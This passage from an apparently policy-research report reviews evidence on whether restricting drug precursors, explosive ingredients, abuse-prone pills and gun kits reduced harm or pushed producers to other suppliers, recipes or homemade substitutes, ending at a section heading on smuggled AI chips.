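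University of Florida's *Federal Law Regulating a Chemical Needed to Make Cocaine Helps Protect Mothers and Babies* (2017) reports that an independent team, Chris Delcher and colleagues in Florida and Texas, found that cocaine-related hospital stays for new mothers and infants fell almost immediately after the 2006 rule. This makes it more likely that cocaine use did drop. It does not help establish whether the rule caused the drop, because they studied the same country at the same time, and Giommoni finds such an immediate fall suspicious.

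Giommoni and colleagues propose a better test. Countries everywhere get their cocaine from South America, so if the 2006 rule left producers short of a chemical, price and purity should have shifted in other importing countries too. If they did not change in Europe, the American decline probably had a domestic cause. But a worldwide shortage would not prove that the rule was responsible, because the new Colombian strategy could also have produced one. Comparing countries supplied from Colombia with those supplied from Peru and Bolivia would help, because a chemical shortage might have affected the second group but Colombian policing should not have.

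Giommoni regards the 1990s methamphetamine results as well supported, partly because Dobkin and Nicosia reached similar ones separately, and does not claim that the studies are wrong. There is therefore fairly strong evidence that removing a chemical can halve the harm from a drug for a year or so, but the evidence that it can do so for most of a decade comes mainly from one team's work on two events.

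### The fentanyl decline since 2023

A much larger fall in drug deaths has since reopened the argument. American deaths from synthetic opioids, mostly fentanyl, rose more than 25-fold in 15 years. They fell 34%, from 72,776 in 2023 to 47,735 in 2024, according to final government figures that Liu presented to Congress in *China's Role in America's Fentanyl Crisis* (2026). *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?* (Vangelov, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, argues that a disruption of the fentanyl trade, possibly tied to Chinese government actions, accounts for much of the drop.

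A shock on this scale has happened before. When Australia's heroin supply dried up in the early 2000s, opioid overdose deaths fell by 60%, according to Petrova's (2026) account of the *Science* study, *Sudden drop in fentanyl overdose deaths linked to Biden-era global supply shock*.

The researchers began with purity, because dealers who run short often dilute the drug instead of charging more. In samples that the DEA tested, fentanyl powder fell from about 25% pure in 2023 to about 11% by the end of 2024. *What's behind the stunning decline in American opioid deaths?*, an article by two of the researchers, Caulkins and Reuter, reports that the amount of fentanyl in counterfeit pills also fell. Seizures were 37% lower in the second half of 2024 than in the first half of 2023. The researchers thought it unlikely that seizures fell because police were looking less hard, since fentanyl was such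 a political priority.

They also counted mentions of a "drought" on the discussion site Reddit and read the posts to confirm that users meant fentanyl. Complaints jumped in July 2023 and became so common that moderators banned them until mid-2024, when they surged again. The researchers acknowledge that Reddit users are not typical of people who take fentanyl. Still, the posts don't depend on police work, and the first jump came at about the right time.

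Mexican groups make most of the fentanyl that Americans use, while Canadian groups import the precursors and make their own. Trouble on the Mexican border or between cartels should therefore not have affected Canada's supply. Yet Canadian opioid deaths, ambulance calls and hospital admissions began to fall in the third quarter of 2023. More of the samples in Canadian laboratories also contained chemical relatives of fentanyl, which suggests that fentanyl itself was scarce. Producers in both countries depend on precursors from China, so the researchers looked there for the cause.

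According to Petrova, China took down online advertisements for precursors, shut several marketplaces and warned its chemical companies about illegal customers. The DEA reported in 2025 that Chinese suppliers had become "wary" of selling abroad. But most of the known measures came too late to start the decline. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to cooperate in November 2023, months after deaths had begun to fall. According to Liu, China added chemicals to its controlled list in September 2024 and July 2025. The United States had charged three Chinese chemical companies in June 2023, which might have frightened other suppliers, though nobody has shown that it did. Chinese enforcement could have deepened or prolonged a shortage that began for another reason. Liu concludes that it "may have contributed", alongside other causes.

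### Rival explanations

Many other things changed around the same time. More people carried naloxone, a drug that reverses overdoses, and treatment became easier to get. Some users moved from injecting to smoking, and fewer young people took up opioids. An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, favours safer habits and naloxone as explanations but accepts that a temporary shortage may have contributed.

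Vangelov and colleagues reply that the end of the pandemic does not fit the timing. Maryland Today's *Study: Global Fentanyl Supply Disruption Led to Drop in Opioid Overdose Deaths* quotes Caulkins as saying that the United States and Canada had "very different policies" but closely parallel epidemics. This is evidence against explanations that depend on one country's health policy, but not against explanations that apply to both countries, such as users having learned to be careful with fentanyl.

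The most detailed challenge is a statistical one by Dasgupta, Sibley and colleagues (2026). *Fentanyl purity and overdose decline* reconstructs the powder purity series from a DEA chart and compares it with deaths in each region. If weaker fentanyl reduced deaths in 2024, deaths should have risen earlier, when fentanyl was getting stronger. Purity doubled between July 2022 and September 2023, but only the West had a higher monthly death rate at the end of that period than at the start.

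| Region | Deaths while purity doubled (July 2022 to September 2023) | Deaths while purity halved (October 2023 to September 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Northeast | −20% | −49% |
| Midwest | −45% | −48% |
| South | −15% | −47% |
| West | +9% | −44% |

Dasgupta and colleagues also showed that two series can correlate because they share a trend, even if neither causes the other. Vangelov and colleagues had reported a correlation of 0.37 between powder purity and deaths. Deaths correlated more strongly, at 0.63, with consumer price inflation, which is not thought to cause overdoses. After Dasgupta and colleagues removed the shared trends, a weak national link between purity and deaths remained. Regionally, the link was statistically significant only in the Northeast and Midwest, and only while purity and deaths were both falling.

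They then questioned the purity figures. In 2023 the DEA told its laboratories to focus on seizures above 800 grams, which tend to be purer than what people buy on the street, so part of the later fall in purity may be an effect of sampling. This weakens both the case for a supply shock and the regional test. If purity never really doubled in 2022–23, the fact that deaths did not rise needs no explanation. The regional test also compares one national purity figure with local deaths over periods of only 12 and 15 months, and it leaves out pills, for which Petrova reports a strong correlation.

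Urine tests, unlike seizure data, don't depend on what police choose to seize. *Decreasing fentanyl concentrations in urinalysis results for methadone treatment admissions* covers adults entering a treatment programme in Chicago between 2023 and 2025. Their fentanyl levels fell each year, while levels of morphine, probably mostly from heroin, held steady. If people had just been using opioids more cautiously, both would probably have fallen. The data come from only one clinic, but they suggest that people there were getting less fentanyl.

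Filter's *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction* objects that less fentanyl in each bag does not mean fewer bags. But the relevant measure of an upstream control is the total amount of fentanyl, which falls if each bag contains less and people do not buy enough extra to make up for it. Filter's more serious objection is that dealers have been adding sedatives such as medetomidine, which complicate overdose treatment, and that a shortage of one drug can encourage the spread of others. INPUD's *Beyond the "fentanyl drought"*, a response from people with experience of drug use, also disputes that cutting the fentanyl supply is a straightforward route to a safer market. Peter Reuter, another of the study's co-authors, told Filter that the Australian heroin shortage had brought substantial benefits on balance "even though methamphetamine use increased in the immediate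 aftermath."

It seems more likely than not that the fentanyl supply really shrank, because purity, pills, seizures, users' complaints and the Canadian figures all changed in the same direction within about a year. It is unknown how many of the avoided deaths this explains. Other causes must account for some of the decline, because deaths were already falling in much of the country while fentanyl was apparently getting stronger, and deaths from drugs other than opioids fell too.

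Past restrictions on precursors often lost their effect quickly, and Vangelov and colleagues warned against assuming that this decline would continue for long. It has lasted longer than experts expected, according to Maryland Today, even though producers can still get other chemicals and use other methods. Liu cites provisional figures of about 38,000 synthetic opioid deaths in 2025, down another fifth from the year before.

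## When drug producers changed supplier, country or recipe

Small methamphetamine producers in the United States used to get their main ingredient, pseudoephedrine or ephedrine, from cold medicines sold in pharmacies. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states restricted sales of these medicines, and in 2006 a federal law set similar limits nationwide. Police then found about a third fewer laboratories, yet the drug seems to have become no harder to get. Producers in Mexico probably replaced much of the lost supply.

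### Cold medicine and Mexican imports

The typical state law capped how much one customer could buy and moved the packets behind the counter or into a locked cabinet. Most states also made buyers show identification, and 24 required shops to keep a log of buyers. Because the states acted in different months, Dobkin and colleagues could compare states that had acted with those that had not, after allowing for nationwide changes and each state's own trend. Police had been finding about 14 laboratories a month in the average state, and the laws reduced that by about five, the 36% fall mentioned earlier.

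The fall was steepest, at 54%, among laboratories that could make between two and eight ounces at a time. Among the largest laboratories it was 22%, which could be due to chance. After weighting each laboratory by its capacity, Dobkin and colleagues estimated that the laws cut a state's production capacity by 26%.

The laws changed little for buyers. A gram had cost $49 on average, and estimates of the laws' effect ranged from a fall of $1.83 to a rise of $2.89, none of them distinguishable from zero. Purity, if anything, rose slightly. Positive drug tests among workers and hospital patients did not change, and neither did arrests.

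One reason is that small laboratories had never made most of the supply. The DEA estimated that domestic laboratories with a capacity below 10 pounds accounted for 35% of American consumption in 2004. Losing a quarter of that output would cut the national supply by about 9%. Even if nothing replaced it, the loss would be hard to see in workplace drug tests, because their margin of error was almost 10% in each direction. A urine test also picks up methamphetamine for three to five days, so a regular user who halves the dose will usually still test positive.

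The unchanged drug tests are therefore weak evidence that other suppliers stepped in. Seizures at the border and in Mexico are more direct evidence. Between 2004 and 2006, the amount of methamphetamine seized at the south-western border rose by 19%, and the number of laboratories seized in Mexico rose by 35%. Dobkin and colleagues also considered whether large pharmacy and supermarket chains had distorted the comparison by planning nationwide limits from about August 2005, before many states had acted. In the 22 states with earlier laws, they found the same pattern of far fewer laboratories and no significant change in purity, consumption or arrests.

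### Estimating a market without imports

Freylejer and Orr (2023), in *Import substitution in illicit methamphetamine markets*, tried to measure how much the Mexican supply mattered. The laws reduced laboratory seizures most in the middle of the United States. Scarcer ingredients alone don't obviously explain why the effect varied by region. Freylejer and Orr attribute the variation to differences in how easily each region could switch to Mexican methamphetamine.

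They then built a model of production and estimated it from laboratory seizures and prices. In the model, the laws raised the cost of making methamphetamine in the United States by between 114% and 190%. That gave Mexican producers an advantage, and their share of the market grew. Giommoni and colleagues report the results for the two ends of the country:

| Area | Import share before | Import share after | Rise in price |
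|---|---|---|---|
| Closest to the Mexican border | About 60% | 75–85% | 30–35% |
| Farthest from the border | 40% | 60–75% | 40–55% |

To measure how much imports had held down the price, Freylejer and Orr calculated how much it would have risen if nobody could switch to Mexican supply. For example, if domestic costs rise by 150% and sellers pass on the full increase, the price also rises by 150% without switching. If it actually rises by only 45%, imports have removed 105 of the 150 percentage points, or 70% of the effect. Freylejer and Orr estimate that substitution removed between 62% and 83% of the effect. In their calculation without substitution, the laws would have more than doubled the price of methamphetamine.

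Giommoni and colleagues call the remaining price increases minimal, although 30–55% is substantial. The increases also conflict with Dobkin and colleagues' finding that the price did not change. This may be partly because Dobkin and colleagues compared states with one another, so they would have missed a simultaneous nationwide price rise. They did find that average purity fell sharply at the end of 2005, which raised the price of a pure gram, but purity had changed by as much before the laws.

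The counterfactual relies on estimates of producers' costs, which they do not publish, and assumes that the laboratories police find are a fair guide to total production. If the price had really doubled without imports, American producers would also have had a strong reason to look for another recipe, and some users might have turned to another drug. Either change would have helped hold the price down, and imports would then have mattered less than the 62–83% suggests.

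That figure also isn't a displacement share, because it concerns price rather than quantity. The same import figures can fit different displacement shares, depending on how much consumption falls. For example, an area near the border might consume 100 units, 60 of them Mexican, before the laws raise the Mexican share to 80%. If consumption stays at 100 units, domestic producers lose 20 and Mexican producers gain 20, so the displacement share is 100%. If the higher price cuts consumption to 90 units, domestic producers lose 22 and Mexican producers gain only 12, so the displacement share is 55%.

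American producers never won the market back. The DEA (2019) reported that laboratory seizures were at their lowest in 15 years, and that domestic producers could not match Mexican groups' industrial-scale production on quantity, quality or cost. Having fewer home laboratories still left the United States better off in one respect, because they produce toxic waste and sometimes catch fire. Dobkin and colleagues count this decline as a success in itself, though some of the harm presumably moved to Mexico with production.

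### Controls in a single country

Synthetic drug production is unusually easy to relocate. It does not depend on any particular territory, climate or harvest (Eligh 2026, *The new drug world*). Producers may not even have to move if they can buy the ingredient they need in a neighbouring country.

Small "kitchen" laboratories dominated the Czech Republic's methamphetamine market, which dates back to the 1970s. In 2007 and 2008, producers usually got their pseudoephedrine from local pharmacies. After the government began to restrict sales in 2009, they turned mainly to medicines from neighbouring countries. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* (Petruželka and Barták, 2020) examined monthly arrests and non-fatal poisonings from 2004 to 2016. Because the rules had tightened over more than a year, the researchers set no starting date and used a statistical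 test to locate any sudden shifts.

Total methamphetamine arrests and poisonings did not shift around 2009, but arrests of foreign nationals rose from about 3 a month before the middle of that year to 8 a month until early 2013 and 15 a month after that. Vietnamese nationals accounted for most of the increase. Police reports describe a gradual takeover, culminating around 2014, by organised groups, some with industrial-scale laboratories. Producers seem to have found a new source of medicine quickly, while the change in who ran the market took about five years.

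Arrest data for 2009, the year the Czech controls began, were missing, so the researchers estimated them from the other years. Poisonings and total arrests both rose in 2013, but the police made drug markets a priority that year, so the rise may reflect policing as much as supply. The statistics on organised crime don't clearly support the police reports. Arrests of organised groups averaged 28 a month in 2008 and 2009, apparently because producers were making as much as they could before the new rules took hold. They then fell to about 4 a month and recovered only to 9 after early 2014, below the 15 a month before 2006. The evidence for growth in foreign involvement is stronger than the evidence for growth in organised crime as a whole.

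Even so, the controls did not visibly reduce use or harm, and they may have left the country with suppliers who are more dangerous to deal with. Petruzelka (2020), in *The relationship between the regulation of licit medications containing pseudoephedrine*, warns of this risk whenever one country or region tightens its rules alone.

Canada's wholesale rules of 2003 and 2004 may also have shifted business to other suppliers. American methamphetamine became purer after the first two rules, while heroin and cocaine did not, so a general change in the drug trade is an unlikely cause. Giommoni and colleagues think that Mexican producers replaced lost Canadian supply. This could explain the higher purity in the United States, but a shift to bigger, more skilled producers would better explain why hospital admissions rose in Canada and were still high when the data ended in 2005. Both may have happened.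 Purity fell after the third rule, but the median was back between 65% and 80% within two years.

British Columbia later made the opposite change, from importing a drug to making it. When a Chinese ban cut the supply of finished fentanyl from 2019 onwards, criminal groups in the province started producing their own with the laboratories, equipment and skills they already had from making methamphetamine. *Shifting North American drug markets and challenges for the system of care* reports that police found one site in May 2021 that could have made an estimated 26 kilograms of pure fentanyl a week, whereas Canadian border officers had seized about 7.4 kilograms in the whole of the previous year. With so much available, dealers also had less need to dilute it, so China's ban probably made the Canadian problem worse.

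### A new recipe for methamphetamine

A producer who buys chemicals abroad or moves abroad can keep making the drug the same way. Changing the recipe is slower because the producer needs a different starting chemical, someone to supply it and people who know how to work with it.

Mexico's controls on ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, which began in 2005 and led to a ban in 2008, forced some producers to change country. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Methamphetamine* describes shortages in some markets in the western half of the United States during much of 2007 and, in places, into early 2008. Some Mexican groups responded by moving production to the United States, particularly California, and small American laboratories became more common again in many areas. Within about four years, controls had pushed production across the U.S.-Mexico border in both directions.

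Producers' lasting response was to return to an old recipe that had fallen out of favour, which used phenyl-2-propanone (P2P) instead of pseudoephedrine. Half of the seized methamphetamine that the DEA analysed in the second quarter of 2010 was made from P2P, and by the third quarter of 2011 the share was 85%, according to The Texas Tribune. P2P thus reached half of the analysed samples about five years after the first import restrictions.

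The switch at first made the producers' methamphetamine somewhat weaker. Ephedrine and pseudoephedrine yield the most potent form of the drug. *Mexico's precursor chemical controls*, by Cunningham, Maxwell and colleagues, associates P2P with weaker types and examines whether the Mexican controls made those types more common in the United States. Potency fell after the 2005 restrictions and again after the 2007 supplier closure, and the effects of the second drop lasted until 2011. For several years, producers also had less methamphetamine to sell.

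The disadvantage then disappeared. *The influence of transformations in supply on methamphetamine initiation* explains that P2P suited large-scale, high-purity production. The number of methamphetamine samples seized in the United States rose by 75% between 2014 and 2019, and Midgette and Reuter (2024) describe the drug as cheaper and more potent than it was in the early 1990s. The U.S. Department of Justice had already concluded in 2010 that getting around Mexico's chemical laws had allowed production to surge.

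The evidence does not establish that the controls left the United States with more methamphetamine than it would otherwise have had. Producers might have taken up P2P anyway once the market was large enough to make industrial production profitable, and demand may have grown for reasons unrelated to the recipe. But producers had preferred pseudoephedrine while they could get it, and the restrictions gave them a reason to improve the P2P method. A 2008 forecast based on the known drawbacks of P2P would have badly underestimated how much supply could return.

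### Ingredients of ingredients

P2P is also regulated, so producers have turned to pre-precursors, the chemicals used to make precursors such as P2P. Most of the methamphetamine chemicals seized in North America are seized in Mexico, and UNODC, the United Nations drugs office, reports that they are mostly P2P and its pre-precursors. InSight Crime, which investigates organised crime in Latin America, found that producers in Mexico rely on a network of brokers to find pre-precursors, which are less regulated.

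Chemists create designer precursors specifically to fall outside the rules, and these chemicals often have no lawful use. At least one exists mainly because it is easy to turn into P2P and was not on the list of restricted chemicals.

Each type creates a different problem for a regulator. A pre-precursor may have many lawful buyers, and a strict control burdens them all. Banning a designer precursor hardly affects lawful industry, but a chemist can design another that the ban doesn't cover. Governments could ban whole families of related chemicals, but that risks banning some that industry needs.

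Formal lists of controlled chemicals change slowly. UN member states placed two fentanyl precursors under international control in 2017, three more in 2022 and another two in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Illicit Fentanyl and Mexico's Role*. Mexico controls eight and keeps more than a dozen others on a watchlist, so officials can look out for a chemical before the law restricts it.

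Making a precursor from other chemicals adds work and must raise producers' costs, but for methamphetamine the increase has evidently been too small to stop the drug from becoming cheaper. It is less clear than the older successes suggest that controls can still cause a large shortage when producers can make precursors this way.

### Chemical shipments to Mexico since 2020

Two papers from NSDPI, a national security research institute at the University of Virginia, look at the more recent trade. The first, *Precursors, Ports, and Pills* (February 2026), found that observed shipments of precursors to Mexico had declined at about the time Mexico reformed its monitoring of chemicals and tightened checks at its ports. It also warned of a high risk of displacement through other routes, false labels and corruption.

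The second paper, *Structural Shifts in Narcotic Precursor Trade to Mexico*, followed in June and covers shipments of narcotics-linked chemicals to Mexico from January 2020 to April 2026. The overall volume stayed broadly stable, but there were changes in the routes, the intermediary countries, the sending companies, their relationships with the receivers and the kinds of chemical.

These findings are compatible if the decline affected some chemicals or routes while others grew. In that case, a monitoring system that followed only the old companies would have recorded a success. But some apparent changes of route may not be real. NSDPI found that certain places appeared to be transit hubs only because a company had registered there, and it advises analysts to check which Mexican port a shipment actually reached.

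A stable total is also weak evidence of the amount of drugs produced. Many of these chemicals have lawful buyers, whose orders could keep the total stable while criminal purchases fell. Mislabelled goods would not appear in the total. The trade record also contains more chemicals associated with cocaine and methamphetamine than fentanyl precursors, so the total could remain stable during a severe fentanyl shortage. The 2026 evidence therefore doesn't contradict the apparent fall in fentanyl supply since 2023. It is better evidence of how quickly suppliers can reorganise than of how much illegal supply has returned.

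### Why these controls failed where others worked

The clearest comparison is between the cold medicine laws and the supplier closures of 1995, which restricted the same ingredients of the same drug in the same country. The closures cut off a large part of the illegal supply, while the cold medicine laws removed perhaps a tenth. Mexican groups already supplied most of the rest and had routes, customers and large laboratories, so they only had to send more to replace what was lost.

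Czech producers could cross a border to buy what their own pharmacies would no longer sell. Fentanyl producers in Mexico and Canada both relied on precursors from China, so moving from one country to the other would not have protected them from the possible Chinese crackdown. According to the Inter-American Dialogue (2026), many experts initially doubted that China could control its thousands of precursor producers. If Chinese action did help cause the shortage, a control can work even with a very large number of sellers, provided that few other countries can replace them.

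Surprise may also make controls more effective. Czech producers knew new rules were coming and increased output beforehand, whereas customers of the companies closed in 1995 and 2007 probably had no such warning. Surprise can't be essential, though, since the American law of 1989 took effect in the normal way and still caused shortages.

Mexico's controls on pseudoephedrine partly succeeded. They reached the main source of American methamphetamine and, together with the 2007 closure, reduced its use for years. No rival supplier was ready to take over, so producers had to develop another recipe, which took much longer than buying from a competitor would have. A second delay is unlikely to last as long, because most Mexican producers no longer need pseudoephedrine and cutting off the remaining supply would do little to stop them.

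## Homemade drugs, explosives and guns under restriction

The Mexican groups that changed their methamphetamine recipe had money, laboratories and skilled workers, and the insurgents in Afghanistan who largely got around a ban on fertiliser had experienced bomb-makers. Individuals who can no longer buy a product may also try to make a substitute, but they need skill, waste more attempts and often risk injury. Most seem to try this only when they cannot buy something similar. When the manufacturer of the painkiller OxyContin made its pills harder to abuse, many American users bought heroin, although instructions for defeating the new pills were available online.

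### Fertiliser bombs in Afghanistan

Afghan insurgents were already making their own explosives before the government banned the main ingredient. Old military munitions were used in 38% of improvised bombs in 2008 and 20% in 2009, according to Afghan defence ministry figures in TerraDaily's *80 pct of bombs in Afghan war made from banned fertiliser*. Fertiliser chemicals had replaced them. A presidential decree of January 2010, listed in the WTO's *Afghanistan #4 (v.2)* (2020), banned the import, production, sale and use of ammonium nitrate fertilisers.

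Almost three years later, the banned fertiliser was still the most common ingredient. Barbero (2012), the American general in charge of countering improvised bombs, told the Senate that more than 85% of the bombs used against coalition forces contained homemade explosives, and that about 70% of these relied on the fertiliser. It came from two factories in Pakistan, where it was legal. The bombs used less than 0.03% of the factories' annual capacity, so a tiny leak from lawful trade was enough to supply them.

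Insurgents were also turning to a second chemical, which Afghanistan had banned too but Pakistan imports for its textile and match industries. Its share of the bombs that investigators examined rose from 13% to 23% in the year to December 2012. The Washington Times (2013) reported that by June 2013 the fertiliser was in 47% of bombs with homemade explosives and the second chemical was in 45%. The fertiliser's share of all bombs had fallen from about 60% to 38% in six months, and the second chemical's share had reached about 36%.

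It is unclear whether a control caused this switch. Both chemicals were illegal in Afghanistan throughout. The Pakistani manufacturer started to label and track its bags, inspect distributors and stop sales in two border provinces, but only from about February 2013, when the second chemical had been gaining for more than a year. These measures may have sped up a change already under way. Insurgents did not consider the second chemical inferior, according to Barbero, so some may have switched by choice.

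Incidents involving improvised bombs rose by 80%, from 9,300 in 2009 to 16,800 in 2011, and then fell by 8% in 2012. These changes are weak evidence of the ban's effect, because the number of targets changed as well. The Congressional Research Service's *Afghanistan* (2013) puts American troops at about 100,000 in June 2011 and 66,000 in September 2012. Barbero himself called the evidence of a further fall in 2013 "pretty anecdotal". GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, found in 2012 that the State Department was not tracking the effects of key American efforts in Pakistan to counter the bombs. It also listed obstacles to those efforts, including substitutes for the fertiliser and smuggling from other neighbouring countries.

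The bombs do not seem to have become less effective. *Insurgent Learning* (Trebbi, Weese and colleagues, 2017) used declassified military records of 94,679 incidents between 2006 and 2014. Of the bombs that insurgents planted, 36,681 exploded and security forces neutralised 43,420. A bomb was as likely to explode in 2014 as in 2006, and one that exploded did about as much damage. The study covers the whole contest between bombers and armies, in which the United States spent about $4 billion a year on research and development alone, so it cannot isolate the effect of the ingredients. The researchers think the bombs would probably have become more effective without that spending. Still, if a ban had forced bomb-makers to use much worse materials, these figures should show some effect.

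### Explosives rules in the United States and Europe

The same problem arises wherever a government restricts one chemical at a time. The National Academies' *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018), an American expert review, cites Northern Ireland, where the authorities restricted individual chemicals and the Provisional IRA changed its tactics but did as much damage as before. The review committee listed 28 chemicals that could be used to make explosives, put ten in the highest priority group and recommended controlling several at once. It warned that chemicals in the lower groups could move up at any time.

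In a substantial majority of recorded bombing incidents in the United States, bombers used commercial explosives, gunpowder or fireworks material instead of making their own explosives, perhaps because these materials are easy to obtain legally. Restricting the ingredients of homemade explosives does little to prevent such incidents. Someone who can't get any explosive may use a knife, a gun or a vehicle instead, as attackers in Europe and the United States have done.

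The European Union first restricted public purchases of chemicals that can be used to make explosives in 2013, and it adopted a stricter regulation in 2019. The 2019 regulation limits public access to listed chemicals and requires reports of suspicious transactions throughout the supply chain, according to the European Parliament's *Marketing and use of explosives precursors* (2019). These reports give the police a chance to notice someone buying ingredients for a bomb, even if the chemicals remain obtainable.

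Early results concern sales and investigations more than attacks. The National Academies found preliminary evidence that the first regulation had reduced the amount of these chemicals on the market and helped the authorities investigate suspicious incidents, at some cost to industry and users. But the European Commission admitted in its *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2018)209* (2018) that some businesses did not know the rules or check their customers, and that some countries did not inspect businesses systematically. Weak enforcement may therefore partly explain the regulation's weak results.

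Between 2015 and 2019, after the EU had adopted its first regulation on the ingredients, terrorists used homemade explosives in attacks on Paris, Brussels, Manchester, Lyon and the London station of Parsons Green. The European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025) cites these attacks as the reason for having rules. The attacks show that some people still got the ingredients, but not how many others failed or gave up. Europol's 2022 report on terrorism, which the Commission quotes, described homemade explosives as still the preferred weapon of jihadist terrorists, although their use of one well-known type had continued to decrease. This change in the type of attack could have come from the controls on ingredients, the danger of handling that explosive, or a change in fashion.

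Attacks are so rare that any effect of the controls on their number would be hard to detect. The United States had no major vehicle bombing between the 1990s and the 2018 review, despite much looser retail controls than Europe's. The European Commission has since asked businesses and the public, in *Marketing and use of explosives precursors*, whether the 2019 regulation works and what it costs.

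### Homemade opioids in Russia

Desomorphine is an opioid that Russian drug users made at home from codeine medicines, mainly around 2010. Many could not find or afford heroin, but pharmacies sold codeine tablets without a prescription. The homemade drug was cheap, wore off quickly and contained residues that destroyed tissue around the injection site. In June 2012 the Russian government made codeine medicines prescription-only, and reports of the drug became much rarer.

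The ingredient was easy to control because it came from one kind of medicine and pharmacies were already regulated. But the evidence is descriptive, and estimates of the number of users were rough. The supply of heroin was also changing at the same time, and some users moved to other drugs. Russia may have got rid of an exceptionally harmful substitute without reducing the number of people who inject drugs.

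### From OxyContin to heroin

The American case involves a switch between products, with no home production. OxyContin pills contain a large dose of the opioid oxycodone, which they are supposed to release over 12 hours. Users could defeat the slow release by crushing the pills. In August 2010 the manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, replaced them with a version that was much harder to crush or dissolve. Purdue gave no public notice, and because it was the only legal maker, no rival could supply the old pills. The number of people misusing OxyContin had fallen about 40% by 2014.

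Over the same four years, the heroin death rate more than tripled, from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people. *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) compared states to test whether the new pill was responsible. Before 2010, the share of people misusing OxyContin ranged from 0.26% in Illinois to 1.15% in Rhode Island, so the new pill should have affected Rhode Island much more. Until then, states with more OxyContin misuse had hardly differed from the others in heroin deaths. Afterwards, heroin deaths rose fastest in the states with the most misuse. The estimates imply that the difference in misuse alone led to about two to three more heroin deaths per 100,000 in Rhode Island than in Illinois by 2013. Alpert and colleagues attribute up to 80% of the national rise in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013 to the new pill.

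Other policies changed around 2010, including a crackdown on Florida clinics that prescribed opioids freely. Excluding Florida did not change the result, and general painkiller misuse did not predict the rise in heroin deaths the way OxyContin misuse did. Evans, Lieber and Power (2018) used monthly data to narrow the timing in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*. Opioid consumption stopped rising in August 2010, and heroin deaths began to climb in September. None of the seven other opioids they checked showed a similar downturn. Heroin use had begun to rise before 2010, as some critics point out, but a gradual rise doesn't explain such a sharp break.

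The increase was largest in states that had both high oxycodone consumption and an established heroin market, which fits the idea that people switch when a substitute is easy to get. Evans and colleagues found that a heroin death replaced each opioid death that the new pill prevented. Alpert and colleagues also found no change in total overdose deaths, though their estimate of the fall in opioid deaths was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

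The displacement share in deaths can reach 100% even if only some users switch, because heroin is more lethal than OxyContin. If heroin killed its users at four times the rate, deaths would stay level if only a quarter of the people who gave up OxyContin moved to heroin. The only direct figures on switching come from a survey of 153 OxyContin users in treatment, which Alpert and colleagues cite. A third of them had replaced OxyContin with other drugs, and 70% of that third, or about 23% of the whole sample, had chosen heroin. Only 3% had stopped taking drugs altogether. People in treatment aren't typical of all users.

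The long-term effect is more disputed. Alpert told the American Economic Association that the new pill might still prevent people from starting to misuse opioids, which would save lives later. But Powell and Pacula (2020), in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, found that the states most exposed to the change had so far seen larger increases in deaths from fentanyl and cocaine, and a higher overdose rate overall. They argue that the change pushed users into illegal markets, where more dangerous drugs later became common. This is plausible but less certain than the break in 2010, because a longer period leaves more room for other causes.

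### Guns made at home

In the United States, licensed manufacturers must put serial numbers on guns, and licensed dealers must check buyers' backgrounds. A privately made firearm is one that someone without a manufacturer's licence has completed, usually without a serial number. Police sent 1,629 suspected privately made firearms to the federal firearms agency, ATF, for tracing in 2017, and 19,273 in 2021. That is almost a twelvefold rise, although they were still only a few per cent of all the guns that police traced.

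Some of the increase probably came from police getting better at recognising and reporting these guns. It is also unclear from the counts whether homemade guns replaced other guns or added to them. A gun built by someone who would fail a background check replaces a regulated or stolen one, while a gun built by a hobbyist who already owns several adds to the total, and either may later turn up at a crime scene. The figures do show that homemade guns are no longer rare and that they are harder to trace than the guns they might replace.

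Most of these American guns came from kits and part-finished components, so their makers did not need to know how to design or print a weapon. In 2022 the federal government began treating some kits as firearms, which meant they required serial numbers and background checks, and the Supreme Court upheld the rule in March 2025. Where ordinary guns are scarce, homemade ones have a mixed record. The man who attacked a synagogue in Halle, Germany, in 2019 killed two people nearby, but his homemade weapons jammed repeatedly. In 2022 a man in Japan killed the former prime minister Shinzo Abe with a homemade gun. These cases suggest that a homemade gun may be reliable enough for one killing but not for a longer attack, though two cases are too few to show how often either happens.

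### Skill as a barrier to substitution

Failed attempts can make a seemingly cheap homemade substitute expensive. If each attempt costs c, counting materials, time and the maker's fear of injury or arrest, and a fraction f of attempts fail, each success costs c / (1 − f) on average. If an attempt costs $100 and half of them fail, a success costs $200, and someone who can buy an illegal substitute for $150 will buy it instead. If a guide reduces failures to one in ten, the cost falls to $111 and making it at home becomes cheaper. A barrier based on danger may not stop the most desperate or committed people, such as a drug user in withdrawal or an insurgent, who may accept an injury risk that would deter almost anybody else.

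Instructions alone may not be enough to get around a restriction. Websites carried detailed methods for defeating OxyContin's new design, but most users probably found them too much effort when they could buy heroin. Trebbi and colleagues think online designs and cheaper materials helped improvised bombs spread worldwide, and they mention the Boston Marathon bombers, who had no military background. They also describe how the IRA passed on bomb-making knowledge to groups in Colombia, Spain and the Palestinian territories, and how the Taliban ran training camps for foreign fighters before 2001. Teaching in person conveys practical knowledge that written instructions may leave out. All of this evidence is descriptive, so it is difficult to estimate how many more people succeed because they have a guide.

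Kits lower the skill barrier more than guides do because the seller has already done the difficult part. Some American shops sell exploding targets for shooting practice as packaged ingredients with instructions. At the time of the National Academies review, no federal agency had explicit authority over their sale, because the ingredients did not count as explosives until the buyer mixed them. A bomber had used such kits in attacks in New York and New Jersey. The fertiliser producers the committee consulted did not sell to the kit makers, and the committee could not determine where the kit makers got their supplies. A rule on kits would restore some of the skill barrier without restricting ordinary sales of the ingredients.

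The barrier matters least when a few skilled people can supply everyone else. If one drug user in a hundred can make a substitute, home production for personal use replaces at most 1% of the lost supply. If that person also sells to 50 others, home production replaces 51%. Small methamphetamine laboratories worked partly this way, and an insurgent group likewise needs only a few bomb-makers. But this works only for goods that a few people can make in sufficient quantity, and replacing imported AI chips takes an entire industry.

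## Smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad

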